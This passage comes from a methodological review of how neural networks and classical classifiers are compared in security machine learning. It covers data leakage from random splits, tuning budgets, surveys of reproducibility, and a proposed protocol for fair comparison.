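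Side-channel traces are another example. An attacker records a signal such as a chip's power use while it encrypts a message, and tries to infer the secret key. If the chip inserts random delays, the useful part of the signal appears at a different position in every trace. For an SVM that treats each position as a separate feature, the signal is then in a different feature each time. A convolutional network applies the same filter along the whole trace and can detect the signal wherever it occurs. Aligning the traces first would help the SVM, but someone has to design the alignment.

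This fits the view of Bouke and colleagues that trees dominate on tabular flow data, while deep learning helps with sequences and raw packets. It also fits NeuralLog's results on the supercomputer logs, although the study didn't test whether the order of events was the reason. A forest trained on counts of each event, or of pairs of neighbouring events, would have been a useful extra baseline.

Neural networks can detect malware from a program's raw bytes, but Abedin and Mehrub recount that in early results, LightGBM on EMBER's features consistently beat MalConv, a convolutional network for raw bytes. In *Bytes to Threats*, Eljamal and Hendawi (2026) introduced MalwareFormer, a transformer that needs no hand-built features. They report that it reached 98.35% accuracy and beat two baselines on every measure that depends on a decision threshold. Its false-positive rate was 1.94%, or 19,400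 false alarms per million harmless files, so its detection rate at a much lower false-positive rate would be more informative. Showing that learned features are better than expert ones would also require a comparison with a tuned LightGBM using EMBER features on the same files.

### What counts toward an equal budget

Pretraining makes it hard to define an equal budget. TabPFN uses no search trials on a new dataset, while a tuned LightGBM might use 200, but TabPFN's developers have already used a great deal of computing on pretraining and probably tried many designs. Each study's share of the pretraining depends on how many studies use the model. If pretraining took 10,000 GPU-hours, the share would be six GPU-minutes if 100,000 studies used the model, and the full 10,000 GPU-hours if only one did.

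The developers' earlier experiments can also cause selection bias. TabArena is public, so a team can score many versions of a model on it and release the best. The reported rating will then be somewhat too high, even if every run followed the rules. A security dataset that the developers have never used would be a less biased test.

Expert features create the same difficulty on the classical side. EMBER's features draw on years of experience with how malware differs from ordinary programs. LightGBM receives these features as input, while a raw-byte network has to learn the differences from the training files. Giving each model 200 tuning trials would make the searches equal in size, but the trial count would leave out the work people had done before either search began.

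A company choosing a detector can compare a single pass of TabPFN with a tuned LightGBM and count only its own computing and staff time, because past work on either method adds nothing to its costs. A researcher who claims that transformers learn better than trees needs a stricter comparison, because the pretraining or the features could explain the result.

Changing one part at a time can separate some of these effects. Ali and colleagues ran the same network, NeuralLog, on raw messages and on templates. Using raw messages added 0.7 points on BGL and 2.7 on HDFS. In malware detection, a team could train LightGBM on the features that a byte-level network has learned, and train a network on EMBER's features. If LightGBM then matched the byte-level network, the network's advantage would come from its learned features, and its final classification layer would add little.

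## Experiments on how security data are split

A comparison of equally tuned models is still unfair if the test data contain near-copies of the training data. Random k-fold cross-validation relies on examples being independent. Security data often aren't, so a random split can leak information about the test data into training. One attack campaign, such as an hour of password guessing against a single server, can produce thousands of almost identical flows. Malware authors release many variants of the same program, known together as a family, and a random split nearly always puts some members of each family in training. A random split also leaks information by training on samples that appeared after the test samples, which no deployed detector can do.

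Suppose a dataset contains 20 attack campaigns of 50 identical flows each. In random ten-fold cross-validation, each of a test flow's 49 copies has about a 90% chance of being in the training data, so practically every test flow has a copy there. Detector A memorises the training flows, so its recall is 1.00 under the random split but only 0.60 when whole campaigns are held out. Detector B learns a more general rule, and its recall is 0.80 under the random split and 0.75 on held-out campaigns.

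In general, recall is d·s + (1 − d)·u, where d is the share of test attacks with a copy in training, s is the recall on those attacks, and u is the recall on the rest. In this example, the worse detector has the higher recall when d exceeds 0.15/0.35, or about 43%. If copies raised both detectors' recall by the same amount, the scores would be too high but the ranking would be right.

### One model, four splits

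The cleanest measurement comes from Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, who kept the model, code and hyperparameters fixed and changed only the split. The task was to identify the type of application behind an encrypted connection from packet sizes, directions and timing. They compared their own neural network with AppScanner, a 2016 method that trains a random forest on summary statistics of packet sizes. One dataset, 5G Traffic, consists of 75 recordings of one application each. The other, CESNET-QUIC22, covers four weeks of traffic on a national research network. The macro-F1 scores were:

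| Split | 5G, network | 5G, forest | CESNET, network | CESNET, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flows | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.781 | 0.768 |
| Whole recordings (5G) or days (CESNET) held out | 0.567 | 0.640 | 0.780 | 0.772 |
| Time-ordered | 0.433 | 0.255 | 0.781 | 0.761 |
| Whole servers held out | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.588 | 0.566 |

On the 5G data, the forest scores higher under three of the splits, but the network scores clearly higher under the time-ordered one. On CESNET, the network scores 0.01 to 0.02 higher under every split, and only holding out servers lowers the scores. The right way to group the data therefore depends on how they were collected.

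On the 5G data, a decision tree given only the recording's identifier reaches a macro-F1 of 0.983 under the random split. The models never receive that identifier, but they may be able to distinguish recordings by packet sizes and timing. Not all of the drop is due to leakage. Some applications have only one or two recordings, so holding out recordings can remove an application from the training set. In one split, every flow from the game Roblox was in the test set, and the only training examples of its class came from another application, Zepeto.

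A strict split doesn't necessarily favour the network. On the dataset where the network did best, boosted trees that used only twenty packet sizes matched it to within the variation between random seeds and trained in three seconds.

### Holding out whole attack campaigns

Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, did a similar study on standard intrusion datasets. Campos first reproduced the usual near-perfect results with random 70/30 splits and stratified 10-fold cross-validation, which keeps the class proportions equal across folds. On CIC-IDS2017, a random forest with default settings reached an F1 of 0.999 in 10-fold cross-validation when it only had to separate attacks from benign traffic. Campos then trained on all campaigns but one and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each campaign. The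 main evaluation covered random forests and XGBoost at four maximum tree depths, but no deep networks. The table shows the best F1 for each:

| Dataset and task | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017, binary | 0.519 | 0.596 |
| CIC-IDS2017, multiclass | 0.082 | 0.506 |
| Corrected CIC-IDS2017, binary | 0.905 | 0.949 |
| Corrected CIC-IDS2017, multiclass | 0.826 | 0.896 |
| CIC-IDS2018, binary | 0.767 | 0.580 |
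| CIC-IDS2018, multiclass | 0.236 | 0.288 |

The forest had scored 0.998 on the multiclass version of CIC-IDS2017 with the random split, so the drop appears very large. But besides changing the split for the campaign tests, Campos also tuned the models, discarded part of the benign training data and merged some attack classes.

The public datasets don't label flows by campaign, so for some attacks Campos used the day of recording instead. A class with only one campaign can't be in both training and test data, so Campos merged related attacks where possible and otherwise left the class out of the multiclass test. For example, password guessing against SSH and against FTP, two different services, became one class with two campaigns, so a model trained on one had to recognise the other. The multiclass model recognised only 0.5% of these flows on CIC-IDS2017. This shows poor generalisation between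 the two attacks, but it is little evidence of how well the model would detect a second campaign of the same attack.

Errors in the data also explain much of the drop. The corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 uses the same raw traffic but has better flow extraction and labels. XGBoost reached 0.949 on it with campaigns held out. Leakage could therefore inflate the binary score on the corrected data by at most about 0.05, far less than the apparent 0.40 on the original data.

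UNSW-NB15 avoids the problem of unseen attack types because each class occurs in all four of its campaign groups. Binary detection remained accurate, with a balanced accuracy (the average recall over the classes) of 99.3% for a forest of depth 7 and 96.9% for XGBoost. Telling attack types apart was much harder, with balanced accuracies of 38.2% for the forest and 25.4% for XGBoost. The forest's multiclass F1 was 0.872 under a random split, but F1 and balanced accuracy are different measures, so the size of the drop is unknown.

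Campos also trained on one CIC dataset and tested on the other. With training on the 2017 data and testing on the 2018 data, the forest's binary F1 was 0.776 and XGBoost's was 0.381. In the opposite direction, they scored 0.459 and 0.274. XGBoost's multiclass F1 was 0.392 from 2017 to 2018 and 0.813 from 2018 to 2017, but the higher score mostly reflects the common classes, since balanced accuracy was only 0.286. XGBoost had beaten the forest on campaigns held out within CIC-IDS2017 but lost to it in both binary transfer tests, so the choice of test can reverse a ranking even between two tree methods.

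### Malware detectors over time

Comparisons of an SVM with a deep network under time-ordered splits come mainly from Android malware. *TESSERACT* (2018) sets three conditions for a realistic test:

- All training samples must be older than all test samples.
- Malware and harmless apps must come from the same period. Otherwise, a detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones.
- The share of malware in the test data must be realistic, which for Android is about 10%. With a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%, F1 is 0.81 when 10% of apps are malware and 0.89 when 90% are.

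The study trained detectors on apps from 2014, tested them month by month on 2015 and 2016, and summarised the monthly F1 scores by the area under time:

AUT = 1/(N − 1) · Σ (Fₖ + Fₖ₊₁)/2, with the sum running from k = 1 to N − 1.

For example, monthly scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 give an AUT of 0.625. Ten-fold cross-validation had suggested that a linear SVM called Drebin and a deep network using the same features performed about equally well. Over the 24 test months, the network had an AUT of 0.64 and the SVM 0.58. The study concluded that the network was more robust to change.

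Several of the same researchers later withdrew that conclusion. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, an extended version of the study, used 259,230 apps and four years of test data:

| Evaluation | SVM | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold cross-validation, F1 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Year 1, AUT | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Year 2, AUT | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Year 3, AUT | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Year 4, AUT | 0.39 | 0.37 |
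| All four years, AUT | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| All four years, retrained every month, AUT | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The network again did better over the first two years combined, by 0.64 to 0.61, but that lead came entirely from the second year. The ranking also depends on how often someone updates the detector. When the researchers added labels for the most uncertain 1% of apps each month, the SVM led by 0.72 to 0.66 over two years, but the network led by 0.65 to 0.63 over four years.

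These differences are small, and the paper doesn't report how much the scores vary between seeds. In another time-ordered experiment in the paper, also with 10% malware, the SVM scored 0.47 and the network 0.36. The main comparison used fixed hyperparameters for both models, with C = 1 for the SVM and ten epochs at one learning rate for the network. The study is strong evidence that random splits overstate how well both methods detect future malware, but it doesn't establish which method is better.

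*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on 858,859 Android apps collected between 2013 and 2025. With features extracted from the app files, a multilayer perceptron had the third-best F1 under random splits (90.6), the second-best on the near future (43.1) and the worst on the more distant future (28.2). LightGBM ranked first, fourth and first on the same tests. The time-ordered rankings are uncertain, however, because the best and worst models were never more than 8 points apart, while the reported spread of each model's F1 was between 17 and 32 points, up from about 6 under random splits. A paired comparison within each test period might still separate the models.

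Outdated thresholds may explain part of these reversals. On the near-future data, XGBoost had the lowest F1 of the six models (39.4) but the highest AUC (84.6). It was still the best at ranking malware above harmless apps, but its threshold for flagging apps no longer suited the new data.

### How leakage can change a ranking

Researchers have directly measured inflated scores and changed rankings, but they have much less evidence for their explanations of why one method gains more than another.

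In these measurements, networks do not consistently gain more from leakage than classical classifiers. The usual explanation, that the model better able to memorise gains more, seems to predict that they would. On the 5G data, holding out recordings lowered the network's score by 0.425 and the forest's by 0.356, which fits the explanation. The time-ordered split lowered the network's score by 0.559 and the forest's by 0.741, which doesn't. On Android malware, the SVM and the network each lost 0.35 between cross-validation and the four-year test. None of these studies measured memorisation itself, and a forest of fully grown trees can memorise its training data too.

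Tuning may add to the problem. If validation flows have copies in the training data, a search will tend to select deep trees or weak regularisation, because these let a model memorise individual campaigns. The results from Campos are consistent with this. With campaigns held out, the shallowest trees had the highest F1 in 10 of the 12 combinations of dataset, task and method. On the corrected CIC-IDS2017 data, XGBoost's binary F1 fell from 0.949 at depth 3 to 0.863 at depth 10. A search on leaky data would plausibly have picked the deeper trees, but Campos didn't report scores by depth under a random split, so this effect wasn't measured.

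Leakage can also hide a real difference between methods by pushing every score towards the maximum. On the 5G data, the network scored 0.992 and the forest 0.996 under the random split, which left little room for one to be better. With recordings held out, the gap grew from 0.004 to 0.073. This result comes from only one dataset, with no spread reported for the forest.

### Whether tuning gains last

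Even without copies in the validation data, a configuration that works well on old data may not be the best one for new data. The largest test of this comes from software engineering and concerns predicting which parts of a program contain defects. Rakha, Miranskyy and da Costa (2025), in *Contrasting the Hyperparameter Tuning Impact Across Software Defect Prediction Scenarios*, tuned 28 learning algorithms on 53 datasets. They measured the improvement over default settings both within the version used for tuning and on the next release.

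The median improvement in recall was 4% within the version and 0% on the next release. Tuning lowered AUC in 3.9% of cases within the version and in 27.4% on the next release. For a multilayer perceptron, the median gain in AUC shrank from 26.5% within the version to 5.9% on the next release.

Changes between releases explain only part of this contrast. The score within a version is the validation score that the search maximised, so it includes selection bias and rarely falls below the default's score. Testing on fresh data from the same version would have separated the two effects, but the study did not do this.

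Some gains from tuning did last into the next release, which affects comparisons between networks and classical methods. With default settings, a small neural network had an average AUC of 0.617 on the next release, and a random forest had 0.677. After tuning, the network had 0.683 and the forest 0.676. The default network was a very weak starting point because it had only one hidden unit. Still, a researcher who skipped tuning because the data would change anyway would have ranked the two methods wrongly. Tuning harmed some classical methods on average, lowering the next-release AUC of a regularised regression model by 3.6%.

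These results come from small networks and ordinary software defects, so the percentages may not carry over to deep networks or attacks. Both neural networks and classical classifiers still need tuning when data change over time, and the tuning has to improve results on later data.

### Grouping the data for tuning and testing

A grouped split puts all examples from the same campaign, malware family or recording in either training or testing. A time-ordered split puts everything before a certain date in training and everything after it in testing. Neither replaces the other, because a long campaign can continue past the cut-off date and appear in both sets, and a split by family can still put samples in training that are newer than those in testing.

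The search needs the same kind of split as the final test. If a team tests on new campaigns but tunes on randomly chosen flows, it selects for the wrong ability, even though the test score itself is unbiased. A time-ordered version works like this:

1. Set aside the latest period as the test set, and move any campaign that crosses the boundary entirely to one side.
2. Divide the earlier data the same way, for example with January to August for training and September to December for validation.
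3. Fit feature selection and scaling on the training part only.
4. Tune both methods, including their thresholds, on the validation part.
5. Retrain each chosen configuration on all the earlier data and test it once.

Kan and colleagues used this approach to choose the share of malware in the training data, validating on the last four months of 2014. This gave 55% for the SVM and 20% for the network. With these shares, AUT over four years rose from 0.50 to 0.51 for the SVM and from 0.49 to 0.53 for the network, which reversed their order. Nested cross-validation also works for grouped data if both the inner and outer splits keep each group whole. *NetCoFi* (2026), a study of encrypted traffic, puts all packets from a flow in the same training, validation or test set. This prevents leakage between packets from the same flow, but not between similar flows.

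To find out which grouping a dataset needs, Sharma and colleagues suggest training a decision tree on one identifier at a time, such as the server address or recording number, and choosing a split under which these trees do no better than guessing. The check takes seconds. On CESNET, however, a tree trained on the server's name still scores 0.791 when whole servers are held out, because the dataset's creators derived the labels from those names. The rule can also be too strict, because a real detector will keep seeing many familiar servers and recognising them may be a legitimate advantage. The split should hold out whatever will be new when someone uses the detector.

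The main drawback of these splits is that they leave few independent test units. Extra flows from one campaign add little information, for the same reason that extra runs on one shared split add little. CIC-IDS2017 has 13,832 password-guessing flows from two campaigns. If the errors within each campaign have a correlation of 0.5, these flows carry about as much information as four independent ones. UNSW-NB15 has four campaign groups, and even if a network beat a forest on all four, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.125. Only more campaigns or longer periods of data can fix this, because more seeds or more flows from the same campaigns don't add independent test units.

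## Surveys of what security papers do and report

The experiments so far show how tuning, seeds, training length and data splits can distort a comparison, but not how many published comparisons have these problems. Several groups have tried to find out by reading large numbers of papers and, in some cases, running the code released with them.

### Two pitfalls in thirty papers

Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers, published over ten years at the four leading security conferences (ACM CCS, IEEE S&P, NDSS and USENIX Security), for ten common mistakes. Two reviewers read each paper independently and then discussed it in front of a third. Before these discussions, their agreement was 0.832 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and values above 0.8 count as reliable. In disputed cases, the reviewers chose the milder rating.

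Two of the ten mistakes directly concern fair comparison. "Biased parameter selection" means a model's final settings depend on the test set, for example because someone tuned hyperparameters or the decision threshold on it. "Inappropriate baseline" means a paper compares its method with no other methods or too few.

| Rating | Biased parameter selection | Inappropriate baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 3 papers | 6 papers |
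| Partly present | 2 | 2 |
| Unclear from the text | 16 | 1 |
| Not present | 9 | 21 |

Biased parameter selection was fully present in 10% of the papers, but the reviewers couldn't judge 16 papers, more than half of the sample, because these didn't describe their hyperparameters or how the researchers had tuned them. The share of papers at least partly affected is therefore between 17%, if all 16 were sound, and 70%, if none were.

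The range for inappropriate baselines is much narrower, at 27% to 30%, but neither this category nor biased parameter selection covers unequal tuning effort. A paper that ran an SVM once with default settings could pass the baseline check because it has a baseline. If it also tried 200 network configurations on validation data, it would still pass the check for biased parameter selection. This imbalance can give the network a large false lead even when the test set plays no part in tuning.

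A third mistake, data snooping, was at least partly present in 22 of the 30 papers. Data snooping includes using the test set to choose features, hyperparameters or algorithms before the final evaluation, training on data from the future, and using test data to remove outliers. The published total doesn't separate these cases. Arp and colleagues chose the 30 papers as representative examples rather than at random, so all these figures are rough guides to the wider literature.

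They also surveyed 135 authors from the 30 papers and received 49 replies, covering 13 of the papers. All respondents agreed that their paper might have at least one of the ten problems, and they named 2.77 on average. The reviewers had found at least three in every paper. Respondents agreed with 63% of the findings on average, and 62% said that biased parameter selection is easy to avoid. Authors who accept the criticism may have been more likely to reply, so agreement among all 135 is probably lower.

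### Hyperparameters and training

A much larger study gives a better idea of how often papers leave out their settings. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, in *Get in Researchers; We’re Measuring Reproducibility* (2023), tried to collect every paper from 2013 to 2022 at the same four conferences that trained and evaluated a machine-learning model. They found 744:

| Reported in the paper | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
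|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | 312 (42%) | 165 (22%) | 267 (36%) |
| Training procedure | 410 (55%) | 166 (22%) | 168 (23%) |

A training description counted as partial if, for example, it left out the number of epochs or the stopping rule, or mentioned cross-validation without giving the number of folds. Nearly half the papers therefore give too little information to check whether a network trained for long enough.

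At most 42% of the papers let a reader judge the tuning, because only that share reported full hyperparameters. A table of final values, such as three layers and a learning rate of 0.001, meets that standard even if the paper omits how many configurations the researchers tried. In the *Show Your Work* sample of language-processing papers, far more gave at least some of their best values than gave the number of trials. Olszewski and colleagues didn't count trials, so their study can't show whether the same is true in security.

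### Tuning the new model and the baseline

The most direct evidence of unequal tuning comes from software engineering. Mukhtar, Jannach and Wotawa (2024), in *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction*, reviewed 56 papers published between 2019 and 2022 at leading conferences. Each proposed a deep network for finding faulty code, and the sample includes detectors of security vulnerabilities. The review recorded separately what the papers reported about the new model and about its baselines:

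| Reported | New model | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Any discussion of tuning | 41 papers | 12 papers |
| Ranges searched | 14 | 4 |
| Best values found | 4 | 0 |
| Code, among 36 working repositories | 35 | 9 |

At least 29 papers discussed tuning their own network but not the baselines. Only five of the 36 repositories contained tuning code. Some papers described a grid search, but their code contained only fixed values, which may have been the last ones the researchers tried.

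The baselines may have been well tuned despite these counts, because a team may have tuned them without saying so or used settings that the baseline's designers had already tuned. But tuning several baselines on several datasets can take days or weeks, and Mukhtar and colleagues find it surprising that researchers would do this work and not mention it. They suspect that some teams put much more effort into their own model. This would favour networks, since the new model in this sample was always a deep network. However, the review doesn't separate classical baselines from older networks, so it can't show how often SVMs in particular were left untuned.

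The same review gives some indirect evidence of tuning on test data. Eighteen of the 56 papers described only a training set and a test set, with no validation set or cross-validation. Since 41 of the 56 discussed tuning, at least three of these 18 must have discussed it too. Those papers may have held back part of the training data without mentioning it, or they may have chosen their settings by test score.

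### Seeds and significance tests

Only 8 of these 56 papers (14%) reported a statistical significance test. In the other 48, readers have to judge from the scores alone whether a lead could be due to chance. Even the eight may have used a test like McNemar's, which compares two trained models and ignores the variation between training runs.

None of these reviews counted how many papers repeated training with different seeds. The closest measure in the study of 744 security papers is the share of released code packages that fixed the split into training, validation and test data (22%), but a fixed split does not show that training was repeated.

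Two older counts from other fields suggest that few papers examine this variation. In a 2021 survey by Liu and colleagues of 147 deep-learning papers in software engineering, about 10% dealt with questions such as a model's stability or its sensitivity to the test data (cited by Mukhtar and colleagues). In a count of 45 machine-learning papers from 2015 to 2018, 8% discussed how randomness affected the model (cited by Olszewski and colleagues). The nearest evidence in security is the PIDSMaker developers' observation, mentioned earlier, that single runs are the norm for provenance-based detectors.

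### Running the released code

Olszewski and colleagues also tested the code. They found code for 298 of the 744 papers (40%), including code that some papers didn't link to. For each package, they followed the instructions, spent up to one hour fixing problems, and trained the model for up to ten hours if the package didn't include a trained one. A result counted as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published score.

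About 56% of the packages didn't run. Another 59 packages, about 20%, ran and gave the published result, so about 8% of the 744 papers had results that were reproduced. A further 4% ran but gave a different result, and most of the rest ran but lacked files, arguments or usable output.

This low figure is mainly due to missing or broken code. In 59 of the 70 cases where a package produced a score that the team could compare with the paper's, the two scores matched. The ten-hour limit may also have put deep networks at a disadvantage, since some needed months of training, while an SVM or a random forest would often finish in time.

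Some conferences now have artifact evaluation committees, which try out the code and data of accepted papers and award badges. USENIX Security introduced one in 2020. In 2022, its committee received 114 submissions and confirmed the results of 65. Across the four conferences, Olszewski and colleagues found no significant change in how often papers released code after 2020 (p = 0.068). This is weak evidence that committees don't help, because the study covers only three years after USENIX Security introduced its committee, and three of the four conferences had no committee in that period.

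*Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 2,009 papers on all security topics at four other conferences. Two of these, ACSAC and WiSec, introduced committees in 2017. The share of papers with code rose from 3% in 2013 to 50% in 2023. Over the whole period, 579 papers released code or data, and about 35% of the packages ran. Among the 324 machine-learning papers, 36% released a package and 39% of those packages ran.

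At ACSAC, packages that had gone through the committee were 7 to 54 percentage points more likely to run than those that hadn't (95% interval). At WiSec, the 95% interval was −18 to 27 points, so there was no clear difference. ACSAC's committee works with the researchers for about a month and lets them fix problems, while WiSec's committee tries the package and reports the result. This may explain the contrast, but submission is voluntary at both conferences, and researchers with well-organised code are probably more likely to submit it.

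A badge may also no longer match what is available online. The follow-up team could still run about two-thirds of the packages that had a badge for reproduced results. Most of the others failed because they needed unreleased data or special hardware.

### Audits by AI agents

AI agents have recently made such checks possible on a larger scale, though so far mostly outside security. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used a language-model agent to compare 100 randomly chosen papers from a leading machine-learning conference with their code. The agent found code for 87 papers, but it could find the code behind every result it traced in only 8. It also reported 609 discrepancies between papers and code. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these and judged 1.7% to be false alarms, but their check did not measure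 how many problems the agent missed.

According to 机器之心's Chinese-language news report *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), the company SAI selected all 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML 2026, another leading machine-learning conference, and finished rerunning 105. It reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight of those 105. The median cost was about $8,900 per paper, far more than a volunteer reviewer could spend.

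The other project was a 19-day public event run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid, 2026) reports that 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers. They fully reproduced 266, or 12%, and verified at least one claim in 51%. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was contradicted or disputed. These verdicts are uncertain because independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, some apparent refutations turned out to be wrong, and many claims remained undecided when files were missing or the tests were too small.

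A higher reproduction rate wouldn't necessarily mean fairer comparisons. If a paper reports that its network scores 0.98 and an SVM 0.95, an agent could confirm both numbers, but it would also have to retune the SVM to find out whether the network would still score higher.

### Reproducible but unfair

The tolerance used to judge a reproduction can be larger than the lead that a paper reports. With a 5% tolerance, a network with a published F1 of 0.98 counts as reproduced if it scores above about 0.93, so a rerun could score below an SVM at 0.95 and still count as a success. The follow-up study allowed 10%, which lowers the limit to about 0.88.

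A comparison can be exactly reproducible and still be unfair. An SVM with a badly chosen γ gives the same low score every time on the same data. If the paper's code also includes the trained network, anyone who runs it will get the same unfair comparison. VulDeePecker, for example, lacked a strong simple baseline, and Arp and colleagues reproduced its network and then beat it with a linear SVM.

A review of similar detectors found that reproducible scores can also depend heavily on the test data. Nong, Sharma and colleagues, in *Open Science in Software Engineering*, collected 55 papers from 2016 to 2020 that proposed deep networks for finding vulnerabilities. They could obtain the tools for only 14. They then limited their tests to tools for C and C++, and their percentages imply the following counts:

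| Stage | Tools |
|---|---|
| Available for C or C++ | 11 |
| Ran | 8 |
| Reproduced the original results | 7 |
| Held up on different real code, without retraining | 1 |
| Held up after retraining on different real code | 2 |

Every tool that ran and had adequate documentation came within one percentage point of its published F1. But the highest F1 on the new data was 52%, while many of the original papers had reported scores of up to 90%. Nong and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the original datasets. Four of the seven reproducible tools had used data that were mostly artificial or contained a far higher share of vulnerable code than real programs do. The experiment doesn't show whether classical classifiers would have done better, because it didn't include any.

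Missing code causes a different problem when a detector later serves as a baseline. Nong and colleagues describe a case in which researchers had to rebuild an earlier detector from its paper and couldn't match its published results. They couldn't tell whether their version was faulty or the original score was too high. If they had compared a new network with the rebuilt detector, part of the network's lead could have come from mistakes in the rebuild. If they had used the published score instead, differences in data or evaluation could have favoured either the network or the earlier detector.

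## A protocol for a fair comparison

In a fair comparison, every method gets a similar chance to do well, and researchers settle all choices before anyone sees the test results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length introduction to that field, describes the first requirement as giving every algorithm "a comparable opportunity to perform well", which need not mean giving them all the same hyperparameters. The procedure below is for a team that wants to claim that a neural network detects attacks better than a classical classifier, or the reverse.

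1. Write down the claim, including the data it covers and the search budget. A testable example is "on malware families absent from training, a multilayer perceptron tuned with 100 trials catches more malware than an RBF SVM tuned with 100 trials". "Deep learning outperforms classical methods" is too vague to test.
2. Choose a split that fits the claim, by family, campaign or date, and store the test data separately. Arp and colleagues recommend doing this as early as data collection, because researchers often compute word weights or embeddings over the whole dataset before they split it.
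3. Decide what information each method may use, which metric decides the comparison, and the smallest gap that would matter in practice. If a company receives 10,000 malicious files a month, one point of recall is worth 100 files.
4. Choose the baselines, including a simple rule and an AutoML system.
5. Write down the search space of every method, including choices such as scaling and rebalancing. Make each method's default configuration its first trial, so that the search can't overlook good defaults. If the best value lies at the edge of its range, widen the range, and do so for every method.
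6. Tune all methods with the same search procedure, budget, validation folds and metric.
7. Set stopping points and decision thresholds on validation data only.
8. Retrain each chosen configuration with several seeds, and repeat steps 6 to 8 on several splits.
9. Score the final models on the test data once. If someone later finds a bug, fix it, rerun every method and report both sets of results.
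10. Report the paired differences between methods with confidence intervals. In results tables, highlight every method that is statistically tied with the best one, as Bouthillier and colleagues recommend.

Step 6 requires the same tuning rule for every method, but the settings chosen will usually differ between methods. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), a comparison of ways to make image models treat groups of people equally, warns that using the same training settings for all methods and datasets can bias the results. Its researchers tuned the settings separately for each method on each dataset, which took over 10,000 GPU-hours.

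### Choosing the baselines

A rule without machine learning, such as a limit on the number of packets, shows whether the data are too easy. A linear model shows whether the task needs anything more complex. For tabular data, the comparison should also include boosted trees.

AutoML helps with a problem of motivation. A team that hopes its network will win has little reason to spend weeks on an SVM, whereas an AutoML program searches just as thoroughly whatever result the team wants. It still needs a fair setup:

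- It should get about as much computing time as the network's search.
- It should use the team's own validation folds. A program that splits the data at random may put members of one malware family on both sides.
- Its decision threshold should follow the same rule as the network's.
- If the claim is about classical methods, the team should exclude neural networks from the models it can choose.

In the SemiScope study, Shu and colleagues call their AutoML baseline's result "illustrative, not head-to-head", because the search was limited to 60 seconds instead of 100 trials. This is a good way to report a baseline that had a different budget. Even in a fair setup, a hand-built classical model may do better than AutoML, as the SVM did in the VulDeePecker comparison.

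When a study has several baselines, the network has to beat the strongest one. If the team claims that the network beats all of them, every comparison must show a clear result, but the team doesn't have to correct for the number of tests. The team does need that correction if it claims that the network beats at least one baseline, because more baselines give the network more chances to win by chance.

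### What "equal budget" means

Researchers disagree about what to hold equal during tuning. The choice can decide which method wins.

| Held equal | Usually favours | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | slow methods, and methods with few settings to tune | Which method is better after the same number of attempts? |
| Amount of computing | fast methods, often classical ones | What does a given amount of computing achieve? |
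| Wall-clock time | methods that run in parallel or on faster hardware | Which detector is better if it has to be ready by a deadline? |
| Nothing, with results shown as a curve over budget | neither | At what budget does the ranking change? |

Trials are easy to count and don't depend on hardware, and giving each method the same number addresses the advantage of picking the best of many attempts. But trials can take very different amounts of time. Suppose a network takes 10 minutes to train, an SVM takes 20 seconds, and each trial uses three validation folds. A hundred trials then take 50 hours for the network and 100 minutes for the SVM.

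Some search methods also make a "trial" hard to define. Successive halving starts many configurations on a small part of the data and continues only with the promising ones. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026), a comparison of tuning methods on tabular data, therefore leaves successive halving out of its trial-by-trial curves and reports the total resources the method used instead. In the same study, both Bayesian search programs choose their first ten configurations at random, so a team that reports Bayesian search with fewer than ten trials may have done random search.

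Giving both methods the same computing budget suits someone who has to pay for the computing. In the example above, a budget of 50 hours, which the network used, would allow 3,000 SVM trials, most of which would probably add little. A budget of 100 minutes, which the SVM used, would allow only three network trials. The main objection is that an hour on a GPU isn't equivalent to an hour on an ordinary processor. Converting both to rental cost solves this, but the ranking can then change with prices.

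Giving each method equal wall-clock time makes sense for a detector that someone has to retrain every night. But a team with ten GPUs can run ten times as many network trials in a night as a team with one, so the result depends partly on the team's equipment.

Plotting performance against budget shows readers which method is best at their own budget. Card and colleagues compared three kinds of word representations for judging the sentiment of film reviews. With less than two hours of tuning, simple fixed word vectors were best. Between about six hours and one day, the pretrained network ELMo, used unchanged, was best, and with larger budgets, such as ten days, retraining ELMo for the task was best. In *Selection Is Not Learning* (2026), a study of language-model training, the ranking changed even more sharply. The new method had the lowest average score at 80% of its default budget and the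 highest from 100% upward. Each variant had only three seeds, so part of that reversal could be noise.

Curves may not show a single winner, and a team can still emphasise the part of the curve where its own method performs best. The team also still has to choose whether to plot performance against trials or hours. A reasonable compromise is to base the main claim on the same number of trials for each method, fixed in advance, and to plot expected validation performance against both trials and computing time.

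#### Does a network need more trials?

A common objection to equal trials is that networks have more hyperparameters and so need a longer search. This is clearly true of grid search, but in random search the number of hyperparameters matters less directly. The chance that at least one of n random trials is among the best 5% of configurations is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 95% for 60 trials, whether the method has two hyperparameters or twenty.

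The objection is still partly right. The best 5% of SVM configurations may all be nearly perfect, while only the best 0.5% of network configurations work well. It would then take about 600 trials to have a 95% chance of finding one of those network configurations. The number of trials needed depends on how rare good configurations are within the chosen ranges, and experience with a method helps researchers choose better ranges.

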